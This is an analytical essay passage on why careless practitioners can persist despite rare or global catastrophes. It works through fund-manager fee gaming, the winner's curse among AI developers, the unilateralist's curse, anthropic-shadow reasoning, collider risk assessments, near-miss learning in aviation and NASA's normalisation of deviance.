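Imitation pays well under the usual contract, which gives the manager 2 per cent of the fund each year and 20 per cent of the profits above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that an imitator running a $100 million fund can expect to earn more than $40 million in ten years without adding anything to his investors' expected returns. A manager who really beat bonds by 10 per cent every year would earn over $80 million in the same period.

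Reformers have proposed several changes to managers' pay, and Foster and Young find that none of them screens out imitators:

- **High-water marks.** The manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. An imitator who otherwise holds bonds sets a new peak every year until the crash.
- **Postponed bonuses.** If the manager has to wait ten years for his bonus, he receives $43.3 million in the example, provided the fund survives. The paper calls this sum the expected value, but its formula leaves out the chance of a crash. Allowing for that chance, the bonus is worth about $17 million on average, and the manager collects the yearly fees as well. That is less than the paper claims but still a great deal for someone without skill.
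- **A stake in the fund.** The manager has to invest his own money. He may be able to cancel the risk with trades elsewhere, and even if he cannot, his stake is worth as much on average as it would be in bonds.

A clawback lets investors recover past bonuses after a crash. It works much like postponing bonuses, since a manager who reaches the end of the contract without a crash keeps everything. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone.

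Penalties fail for the same reason. Suppose a manager must put down a deposit D, which he loses if the fund crashes, and earns a fee F if it succeeds. Let X be the factor by which a skilled manager beats bonds over the whole period. A skilled manager could invest the deposit for himself instead, so he opens a fund only if F > D(X − 1). An imitator succeeds with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so he opens a fund only if F/X > D(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives the skilled manager's condition, so any deposit large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers.

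This result assumes that managers care only about average earnings, although Foster and Young note that a cautious imitator could spread his risk over several funds. It also assumes that the skilled manager could earn exceptional returns by investing the deposit himself. A careful builder or chemical manufacturer usually can't do that, so penalties may separate careful from careless practitioners better outside finance, as long as the practitioners can pay them.

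Foster and Young show what managers can do undetected, but not how many try it. They cite a finding that many share-trading funds have returns resembling those of an option seller, though this does not prove that the managers intended it. The intention makes little difference to investors, because a manager who sincerely believes he has outsmarted the market exposes them to the same crash as a swindler does.

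### Leaders who underestimate the danger

Honest mistakes can also determine which company leads a dangerous industry. In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated its value most, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Something similar could happen when companies judge a danger, because the company that thinks its product is safest will tend to spend the least on precautions and release it soonest.

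Two works make this argument about AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that liability affects a company only through the company's own view of the risk. The keenest developers may therefore be those that believe, "however irrationally", that their models are the safest, rather than those whose models actually are. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks. He thinks the underestimate is probably substantial, because the risks are so large and uncertain, and proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy.

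Suppose ten companies face the same danger and their estimates of the risk have no general bias, but only about two-thirds fall within a factor of three of the truth. The lowest estimate will typically be about a fifth of the true risk, compared with a little over half if there are only two companies. With more competitors, the company that takes the lead therefore tends to underestimate the risk by more, even though the companies are no worse at judging it.

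The argument is weaker if the companies differ in safety. A company that thinks its product is the safest may be right, and then its lead is good for safety. The winner's curse dominates when companies' errors in judging safety are larger than the true differences between them. Frequent accidents let companies correct those errors. When failures are rare, the leader's clean record does little to correct a mistake and may even seem to confirm it. Neither work offers data on how wrong the leading developers are, so the winner's curse is plausible, but its size is unknown.

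### Reputation, pride and fear

Practitioners may be careful even without accidents, because they value their reputations, take pride in their work and want to stay alive. In the rare-accident trade, these motives would have to cut the growth advantage of carelessness from 2 per cent to below 0.09 per cent to stop the careless from gaining ground.

Concern for reputation makes people careful only if others can tell care from carelessness. Foster and Young acknowledge that a manager who wants to build a long-term reputation may avoid a strategy that could wipe out his fund. But an imitator who uses such a strategy has the same record as a skilled manager until the crash, so he earns the same reputation and attracts as much new money despite the risk he is taking.

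Reputation works better among people who can inspect one another, because they don't have to rely on clean records alone. American nuclear power companies are members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that commentators have found it very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. Trout attributes the success of this self-regulation to peer pressure, to public trust so fragile that one company's failure could hurt all the others, and to a constant threat of government action.

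Professional pride can keep a practitioner careful even when nobody is watching, but it does not stop a less scrupulous competitor from growing faster, and it gives him no way of knowing whether his precautions are enough. Eypasch and colleagues aimed their advice at conscientious surgeons, who may take a run of operations without a disaster as proof that a technique is safe.

Fear for one's own life should be the strongest of these motives, and in one respect it is stronger than a financial stake. A manager who invests in his own fund shares its gains as well as its losses, whereas a pilot gains only time or admiration by risking his life. If every accident were fatal, a careless practitioner in the rare-accident trade would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying in one over a 40-year career, compared with 0.4 per cent for a careful one. Someone who knew those figures might well accept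 slower growth. But practitioners cannot learn them from their own experience, because 96 in every 100 careless ones would finish their careers unharmed. Stockton Rush dived in the Titan despite having every reason to fear it would fail. Managers who cut maintenance budgets are often not on board, so this fear does not restrain them.

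## Global failures: no one is left to be selected

So far, an accident in the imaginary trade has ended only the practice where it happened. Suppose instead that any accident kills everyone, including people outside the trade. The trade still has 50 careful and 50 careless practitioners, and accidents are rare, with a yearly rate of 0.01 per cent for each careful practitioner and 0.1 per cent for each careless one.

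The trade gets through a year only if all 100 practitioners avoid a failure:

chance of a safe year = 0.9999^50 × 0.999^50 ≈ 0.946

The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 5.4 per cent a year and 67 per cent over 20 years. Careless practitioners create ten-elevenths of that risk. But whenever the trade reaches its twentieth year, all 50 careless practitioners are still practising, because a failure by any one of them would have ended the trade. They would still make up half of it after a thousand years without a catastrophe.

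| Failures | Chance that the trade lasts 20 years | Careless share if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and local | Practically certain | 13% |
| Rare and local | Practically certain | 49.5% |
| Frequent and global | Practically nil | 50% |
| Rare and global | 33% | 50% |

High accident rates speed up selection when failures are local, but only end the trade sooner when failures are global. At the high rates of 1 and 10 per cent, the trade would have a 0.3 per cent chance of surviving its first year.

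The result holds for any accident rates and any length of time. Selection needs some practitioners to go while others stay, and a global failure leaves either everyone or no one. In the odds formula, the factor that compares the survival of careless and careful practitioners becomes 1, which leaves only the growth advantage g:

odds after t safe years = starting odds × (1 + g)^t

When failures were rare but local, carelessness had to add 0.09 per cent a year to growth before careless practitioners increased their share of the trade. When failures are global, any advantage is enough. If carelessness adds 2 per cent a year to growth, careless practitioners will account for 60 per cent of the trade's activity after 20 years without a failure and 88 per cent after 100.

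### Why sharing the harm is not enough

Nobody can learn from a global failure either, so only deterrence is left. Whoever causes the failure dies too, which gives him a reason to be careful, but his own life is only one of about eight billion at stake. Suppose a practitioner would accept a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of his own death in return for a large income. If the risk is global, the same choice causes eight million expected deaths a year among other people, who get none of the income.

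Economists call a harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality. A global catastrophe is an unusual one because it also harms the practitioner who causes it, but he still takes too much risk if he counts only the harm to himself. The remedy, in principle, is to make him count the harm to others too, either by charging him for it or by persuading him to care about them.

Even practitioners who cared about everyone equally would take too many dangerous steps if each could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of 20 countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the whole planet.

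Suppose that the step really is harmful and that each country has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Better individual judgement helps less than one might expect. If each country halved its error rate to 2.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them went ahead would still be 40 per cent. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, each country could be wrong only about once in 400 such decisions.

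Bostrom and his co-authors derive the individual error rate from a simple model. Each actor estimates a step's value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error, a single actor goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent. No actor in the model is selfish or biased towards action, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, as with the winner's curse in auctions.

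This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all 20 countries relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone acted would stay at 5 per cent. In real cases, errors are probably partly shared.

### Ways to lift the curse

Charging actors for the harm they expect to cause would not solve the unilateralist's curse, since an actor who wrongly thinks a step is safe expects to pay nothing. The actors need to combine their judgements instead. If the 20 countries took a majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly approving the step would be about one in two billion. Shared mistakes would make the real chance much higher, but a vote would still prevent a single overoptimistic country from taking the step alone.

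Actors can also correct for the curse without communicating, by asking what it would mean if they alone were in favour. In one version of the model, where the true values of possible steps also vary with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if the step seems worth at least 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses this point and objects to treating the curse as a flaw of any group whose members can act alone. But the correction requires actors to know roughly how many others could take the step and how reliable everyone's estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, so they also propose simpler norms, such as deferring to existing laws or to a vote.

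American microbiologists adopted a norm of this kind in 1974, when they suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous new pathogens. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, biologists kept to the moratorium even though they disagreed about the danger. A single laboratory could have broken it. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed to resume most of the work under strict guidelines. Paul Berg, who had chaired the committee that requested the pause, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on at the time.

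The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a beneficial step. If a safety treaty needs all 20 countries to ratify it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing.

The main objection is that people acting alone have done a lot of good. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that their principle might not have improved history on the whole. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his peers with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case partly on their concession.

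The objection is weaker for global failures, because history's mavericks took risks that humanity could survive. When Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, he started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland, but the damage was local. A society can benefit from many such gambles even if some go badly wrong, but those benefits may not make up for a gamble that could wipe out humanity.

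### Selection among planets

Selection could work again if there were many separate worlds. Suppose there are many planets, half with 100 careful practitioners each and half with 100 careless ones each, all with the rare accident rates. After 20 years, 82 per cent of the careful planets survive, but only 14 per cent of the careless ones. Careless planets then make up 14 per cent of the survivors, nearly the same as the careless share after 20 years in the trade with frequent local accidents.

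On this scale, the destruction of a planet is a local failure. But it doesn't make the inhabitants of any planet safer, because the mix of practitioners on each planet never changes. Most people on the careless planets die, including those who campaigned for more care, and people on the surviving planets face the same yearly risk as before. Only an outsider could benefit, such as a settler choosing where to live. The same is true of isolated societies on Earth, and disasters could select among them only if each one stayed within a single society.

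An inhabitant of a surviving planet might still learn something from its survival. If he started with even odds that his planet was careful and then saw it survive for 20 years, the figures above suggest he should raise that probability to 86 per cent. Some philosophers and physicists have denied that this reasoning is valid.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records are misleading about the worst risks, because people can look back only on a past that allowed them to exist. If an eruption or an asteroid had wiped out humanity or its ancestors, nobody would be here to record it. The paper calls this unobservable region of possible histories the anthropic shadow.

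Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P during some past period, and if it happens, humans survive with probability Q. In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would then have no catastrophe. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50 have a catastrophe in their past:

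P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

The true probability was 0.5, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković introduced this ratio, the overconfidence parameter, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The ratio rises without limit as Q approaches zero, so the 2010 paper concludes that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

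The argument applies to hazards whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues point out that hardly any known craters are both very large and recent, as one would expect if large recent impacts prevented observers from evolving. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected by this bias. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and would be alive to count them however many there were.

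Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's survival. If events that sterilise planets were common, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before such an event could strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They used this and the ages of other planets to calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such natural events happen at most once in a billion years.

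### Why survival is evidence after all

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. The figure of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the probability is 0.5. He should expect to find fewer catastrophes in his past than that probability suggests. But if he is trying to estimate the probability, he must also consider that he would probably not be here if it were high.

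An example with more than one period shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose that people have lived through 11 periods and found traces of one eruption, and that nine eruptions in ten would have killed everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is one-half per period or one in 11, which is the frequency they have observed. Their evidence changes the odds as follows:

| Evidence | Effect on the odds |
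|---|---|
| They have survived 11 periods | 281 to 1 in favour of the lower rate |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate |
| Both together | 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow, and the first row more than cancels it. The combined odds would also be 72 to 1 if eruptions were harmless, because the one-in-ten chance of surviving the eruption reduces the probability of the evidence equally under both rates.

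Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her evidence about the Earth. She can take the Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same facts about both planets has no relevant evidence that she lacks, so he should reach the same conclusion.

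Life's long survival is evidence about how often fatal eruptions happen, because it depends heavily on their frequency. The shadow seems convincing because of a comparison with fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones, and humans likewise could never have found a fatal eruption in their past. But the comparison fails because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond.

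Thomas applies the same reasoning to the planetary ages. He finds that Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives a typical time between sterilising events of at least 2.5 billion years, at 95 per cent confidence. Treating the time since the Big Bang as free of such events gives a more reassuring figure of at least 4.5 billion years.

Thomas's case is not quite conclusive, because philosophers disagree about how people should reason about their own place among all observers. Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in an online forum post, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, where Lukas Finnveden looked for an anthropic shadow under one contested rule, which tells each person to reason as if picked at random from all the observers who ever exist. Finnveden imagined two planets and even odds that the risk per period was one-half or one-tenth. Surviving one period would normally lower the probability of the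 higher risk from 50 to 35.7 per cent, but under this rule the probability falls only to 38.5 per cent.

Another participant, Trammell, attributed even that small difference to a separate puzzle about the total number of observers. In a full shadow, people would learn nothing from their survival, but this requires them to compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for such a rule. Thomas therefore seems right about the main point, and an inhabitant of one of the imaginary planets may raise his confidence to 86 per cent.

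A record free of global failures is thus as good as any other clean record, but the rule of three still applies to it. The record is very reassuring for natural hazards, where it covers billions of years, but it is short for technologies. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and if the yearly risk that they would destroy it had been constant, that record would rule out only rates above about 3.6 per cent. In the trade where one failure ends everything, 20 safe years rule out only yearly risks above about 14 per cent, while the real risk is 5.4 per cent. People there have good reason to abandon the most pessimistic estimates, but they can't tell from their survival whether the trade is acceptably safe.

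### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Scientists have had to decide more than once whether to run an experiment that some people feared would destroy the world. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the heat of an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on theory and calculation. The results satisfied them, and they exploded the first bomb in 1945.

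Accounts conflict on how they judged the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. According to her, the calculations came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts notes that Compton never disputed Buck's article in the three years before he died, and infers that he probably accepted such a limit. His silence is weak evidence, but there seems to be no other record of an acceptable limit.

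The two accounts describe different decisions. In Bethe's, the physicists had excluded the danger and so had no risk to weigh. In Buck's, Compton accepted a risk equivalent to about 7,000 deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting future generations. He told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, yet he was willing to accept some chance of ending mankind. In either case, a few scientists and officials decided in secret, and the public learned of the danger only many years later.

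Unlike the physicists, the biologists who met at Asilomar had no theory strong enough to support a calculation. AI Impacts observes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess this and other dangers. The committee concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

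In the committee's report, Busza and colleagues considered the theoretical arguments sufficient to rule out a disaster. The committee also derived upper limits on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. These limits ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Separately, Dar and colleagues used the observed frequency of exploding stars to set a limit of two in 100 million, which they called safe.

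The dispute over the anthropic shadow affects how strong such arguments are. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that colliders were safe because the Earth and Moon had survived about 4.5 billion years of more energetic natural collisions. Ćirković and colleagues reject that argument for disasters that would leave no observers, and criticise a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva for repeating it. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival counts as evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 4.5 billion safe years would put an upper limit of about one in 1.5 billion a year on the natural risk, and colliders cause far fewer such collisions than cosmic rays do. The argument still depends on natural collisions being similar enough to those in a collider. Dar's evidence avoids the dispute because people on Earth can survive and observe the explosion of a distant star.

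In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent disputed that these limits were low enough. With a world population of six billion, a two in 100 million chance of extinction amounts to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, by radiation for instance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because two in 100 million was an upper limit and the true risk might have been zero, but someone who has only an upper limit still has to decide whether it is low enough. Kent used accepted standards for radiation hazards to propose a maximum risk of one in a quadrillion (10^15) a year, or one in 10^22 if future generations count.

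Busza and colleagues called their limits comfortable in the first version of their report, but they removed that description from the final version and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate. At Brookhaven, the physicists began their assessment only a year before the collider started up, apparently because of unexpected press attention. The director of the laboratory that had built the collider chose the committee.

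## Whether near misses and smaller accidents can do the work

Most kinds of catastrophe have smaller accidents or near misses that people can learn from, though the physicists at Brookhaven had no minor strangelet accident to study. Valves stick and pumps fail at many power stations before a reactor melts down, and many pairs of airliners pass too close for every pair that collides. If such events drive out careless practitioners or teach them to take more care, a field could correct its risk-taking without ever having the failure that kills everyone.

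Near misses and smaller accidents can correct risk-taking only under four conditions. They must share causes with the catastrophe, so that a practitioner who has many of them is also more likely to cause it. Somebody has to notice and understand them. Enough of them must happen before the catastrophe does. And somebody has to respond by removing practitioners or changing how they work.

### A hundred near misses for every catastrophe

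Suppose that near misses are 100 times as frequent as failures in the trade where any failure kills everyone. Each year, a careful practitioner then has a 1 per cent chance of a near miss and still has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. For a careless practitioner, the chances are 10 per cent and still 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that every near miss closes the practice where it happened, perhaps because a regulator withdraws the licence.

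Near misses now remove people as fast as accidents did in the trade with frequent local failures. If the world lasts 20 years, the careless share again falls to 13 per cent. But practitioners who have not yet had a near miss can still cause the catastrophe. Over 20 years the careful put in about 910 years of practice between them and the careless about 439, so the expected number of catastrophes is:

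0.0001 × 910 + 0.001 × 439 ≈ 0.53

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.53), or about 41 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if nobody responds to near misses. The yearly risk falls from 5.4 to 1.0 per cent, but most of the danger comes early, while many careless practitioners are still at work. The chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years alone is 31 per cent.

Some of the improvement comes from the trade shrinking to about 47 practitioners. If newcomers filled every vacancy, and were careless as often as the people already there, the chance of a catastrophe would be 52 per cent. The table compares this with other responses, including the kind of learning assumed earlier, in which everyone cuts his own risk by 2 per cent after each event:

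| Response to near misses | Careless share after 20 years | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| One in ten ends a practice | 45% | 64% |
| Each ends a practice, and newcomers fill the gaps | 13% | 52% |
| Nobody leaves, but everyone learns a little | 50% | 44% |
| Each ends a practice, and nobody joins | 13% | 41% |

These figures assume that outsiders hear of every near miss. If the careless reported only one in ten of theirs, both groups would appear to have a near-miss rate of 1 per cent. Removal would then leave the mix at half and half, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. Closing a practice after every near miss gives practitioners a strong reason to conceal near misses, which is why American aviation regulators offer some protection from penalties to pilots who report their own mistakes. A trade may have to accept less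 selection to get the reports it needs for learning.

### Trial without error

Aaron Wildavsky thought a society that tries to prevent every error ends up less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that people show a new activity to be harmless before they try it. Nobody can foresee every outcome, so a society that took this demand literally could do nothing new. Even a weaker version makes new methods more expensive, which prolongs old hazards that those methods would have reduced. A ban on a new pesticide, for example, may keep farmers using an older, more poisonous one.

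Wildavsky had made a related argument with the anthropologist Mary Douglas in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argue that people become safer over time by correcting errors, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. They add that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may have no experience of it.

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in 1991 that some organisations cannot risk making an error. They studied American air traffic control, electricity grid management, firefighting teams and two aircraft carriers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that La Porte and his fellow researchers credited the good records of such organisations to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to problems. Later researchers added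 a preoccupation with failure and a willingness to defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

Leveson and colleagues offer a different explanation, which brings the two sides closer together. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers designed it so that mistakes don't spread. Controllers work in separate sectors with few points of contact, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct most mistakes before anyone is in danger. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert their planes, particularly in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited. These organisations make errors all the time, but they have arranged their work so that the errors stay small. Wildavsky's trial and error can continue only where people know how to keep errors small.

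After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, even with good organisation. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before anyone can understand and stop it. Backup devices can make matters worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risk.

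The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, but they give Perrow's theory only limited support. Leveson and colleagues observe that they can be read as evidence of either good luck or effective safeguards. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, although Perrow places nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems. As with nuclear war, however, that record is too short to rule out a yearly risk of a few per cent. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled some industries were partly by their accident rates, in which case his theory would fit their records whether or not it was true.

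### Reading luck as success

People can learn from a near miss only if they see it as a warning. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term to events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. This reasonably excludes last-minute rescues, since a rescue is some evidence that the rescuers can do it again. Surviving a mudslide because of where the trees happened to stand, an example given by PreventionWeb, does not make a house any safer.

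In the imaginary trade, a near miss is as strong evidence of carelessness as an accident. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a practitioner is careless should raise it to 91 per cent after a near miss. If he instead counts the year as a success because nothing bad happened, he will lower it to 48 per cent.

People often judge a near miss as if it were a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate the manager of a space mission. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed, although luck accounted for much of the difference in outcomes.

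Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. All participants received the same data about how often something fails, and one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt in less danger. Because both groups had the same data, the difference came from how people felt about the risk, not from a better estimate of it.

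How a near miss is described strongly affects whether people become more cautious afterwards. Tinsley and colleagues tested this with scenarios about a hurricane threatening a home, a cruise in the path of a storm and an oil rig in danger from one. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In later hurricane experiments, people who heard of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard of none, but this effect disappeared when the near miss had visible bad consequences. Investigators can therefore make a near miss more useful by spelling out how it could have ended. However, these were hypothetical choices by people with little at stake, and a pilot who has nearly died may not need to be told how the flight could have ended.

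### What airlines learn from

American airlines are a good case for studying learning from near misses because they record many of them but have few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, put the risk at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers and asked whether an industry with so few failures could keep improving.

A study of data from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and after those of other airlines, as The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from near misses only if they belonged to a recognised category that had caused accidents before.

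Near misses helped airlines remember the lessons of past accidents but did much less to warn them of accidents that had not happened yet. This is discouraging for rare catastrophes, because an unprecedented one has no past accident to make people take its near misses seriously. Peter Madsen, who led the study, told The Daily Universe that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, so other industries probably learn less from theirs.

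Even a complete count can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of tracking data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Encounters between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
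| Minneapolis–St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Madsen and his co-authors asked whether Atlanta's many close calls made a collision there more likely, or showed that its staff were good at handling aircraft at close quarters. According to the press release, close calls were 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but per encounter they were about 11 per cent less frequent, so the release presumably divided by something else, such as the number of flights. Memphis's five close calls stand out more, because at the combined rate of the other three airports it would have had five or more in only about one month in a hundred. But five is a small number, and an inspector would have to visit before blaming anyone.

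### How NASA got used to damage

A practice that breaks a safety standard can come to seem normal if nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. She worked from the official records and interviews with people involved.

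Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas damaged the rings on several early flights, though the designers had expected no damage. Each time, the shuttle came home safely and engineers found a reason to regard that amount of damage as acceptable, so the next flight's damage looked ordinary. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules while the organisation gradually changed what it counted as an acceptable risk.

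Each joint had a second ring as a backup in case the first one failed. Leveson and colleagues note that the decision to launch in cold weather rested partly on this second ring, although whatever made one ring fail could also make the other fail.

The warning was in NASA's own data. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold would stiffen the rings. The flights with damaged rings showed no clear link with temperature, because some had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the flights without damage:

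| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. NASA therefore had near misses that shared a cause with the catastrophe, engineers who had noticed them, and years to respond, but it did not respond adequately. It redesigned the joints after the disaster, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights too, and NASA had become used to it.

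An organisation may also report fewer near misses when its risks are greater. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's research on anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that staff were less likely to report a near miss as one when the agency placed less emphasis on safety. A falling count could therefore mean either that the work had become safer or that people had stopped looking for near misses.

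Pilots can get used to risk as well. On 5 March 2000 the crew of Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and fast to a short runway at Burbank, California, a manoeuvre known as a "slam dunk". It had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident, and the crew would have had one more apparent success.

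### Whether accidents stop a technology

An accident can affect a whole trade, not just the practitioner responsible. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider accidents as one way humanity might come to ban the development of extremely powerful AI. An accident could convince governments of the danger and give them an obvious measure to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it.

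They expect larger accidents to be more persuasive but less likely to happen, and an accident that is too large leaves nobody to pass the ban. People must also be able to see that the AI system caused the harm and that its developers could not have prevented it with a minor change. That last requirement is hard to meet, because blaming an operator or fixing one fault is nearly always easier than giving up a technology.

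There are historical examples on both sides. The Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended passenger travel by airship. Three Mile Island injured nobody, yet it did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry and led it to set up a body for peer inspection. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and no country has given up engines or cars. Cappelen and colleagues add that no restriction that followed an accident has lasted anywhere near the thousands of years they want humanity to survive.

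The nuclear example has another weakness as a model of correction, which is that an accident can shrink an industry without making the world safer. The restraint applied to careful and careless operators alike, and much of the electricity that new reactors would have supplied came from coal, which has killed far more people than nuclear power.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

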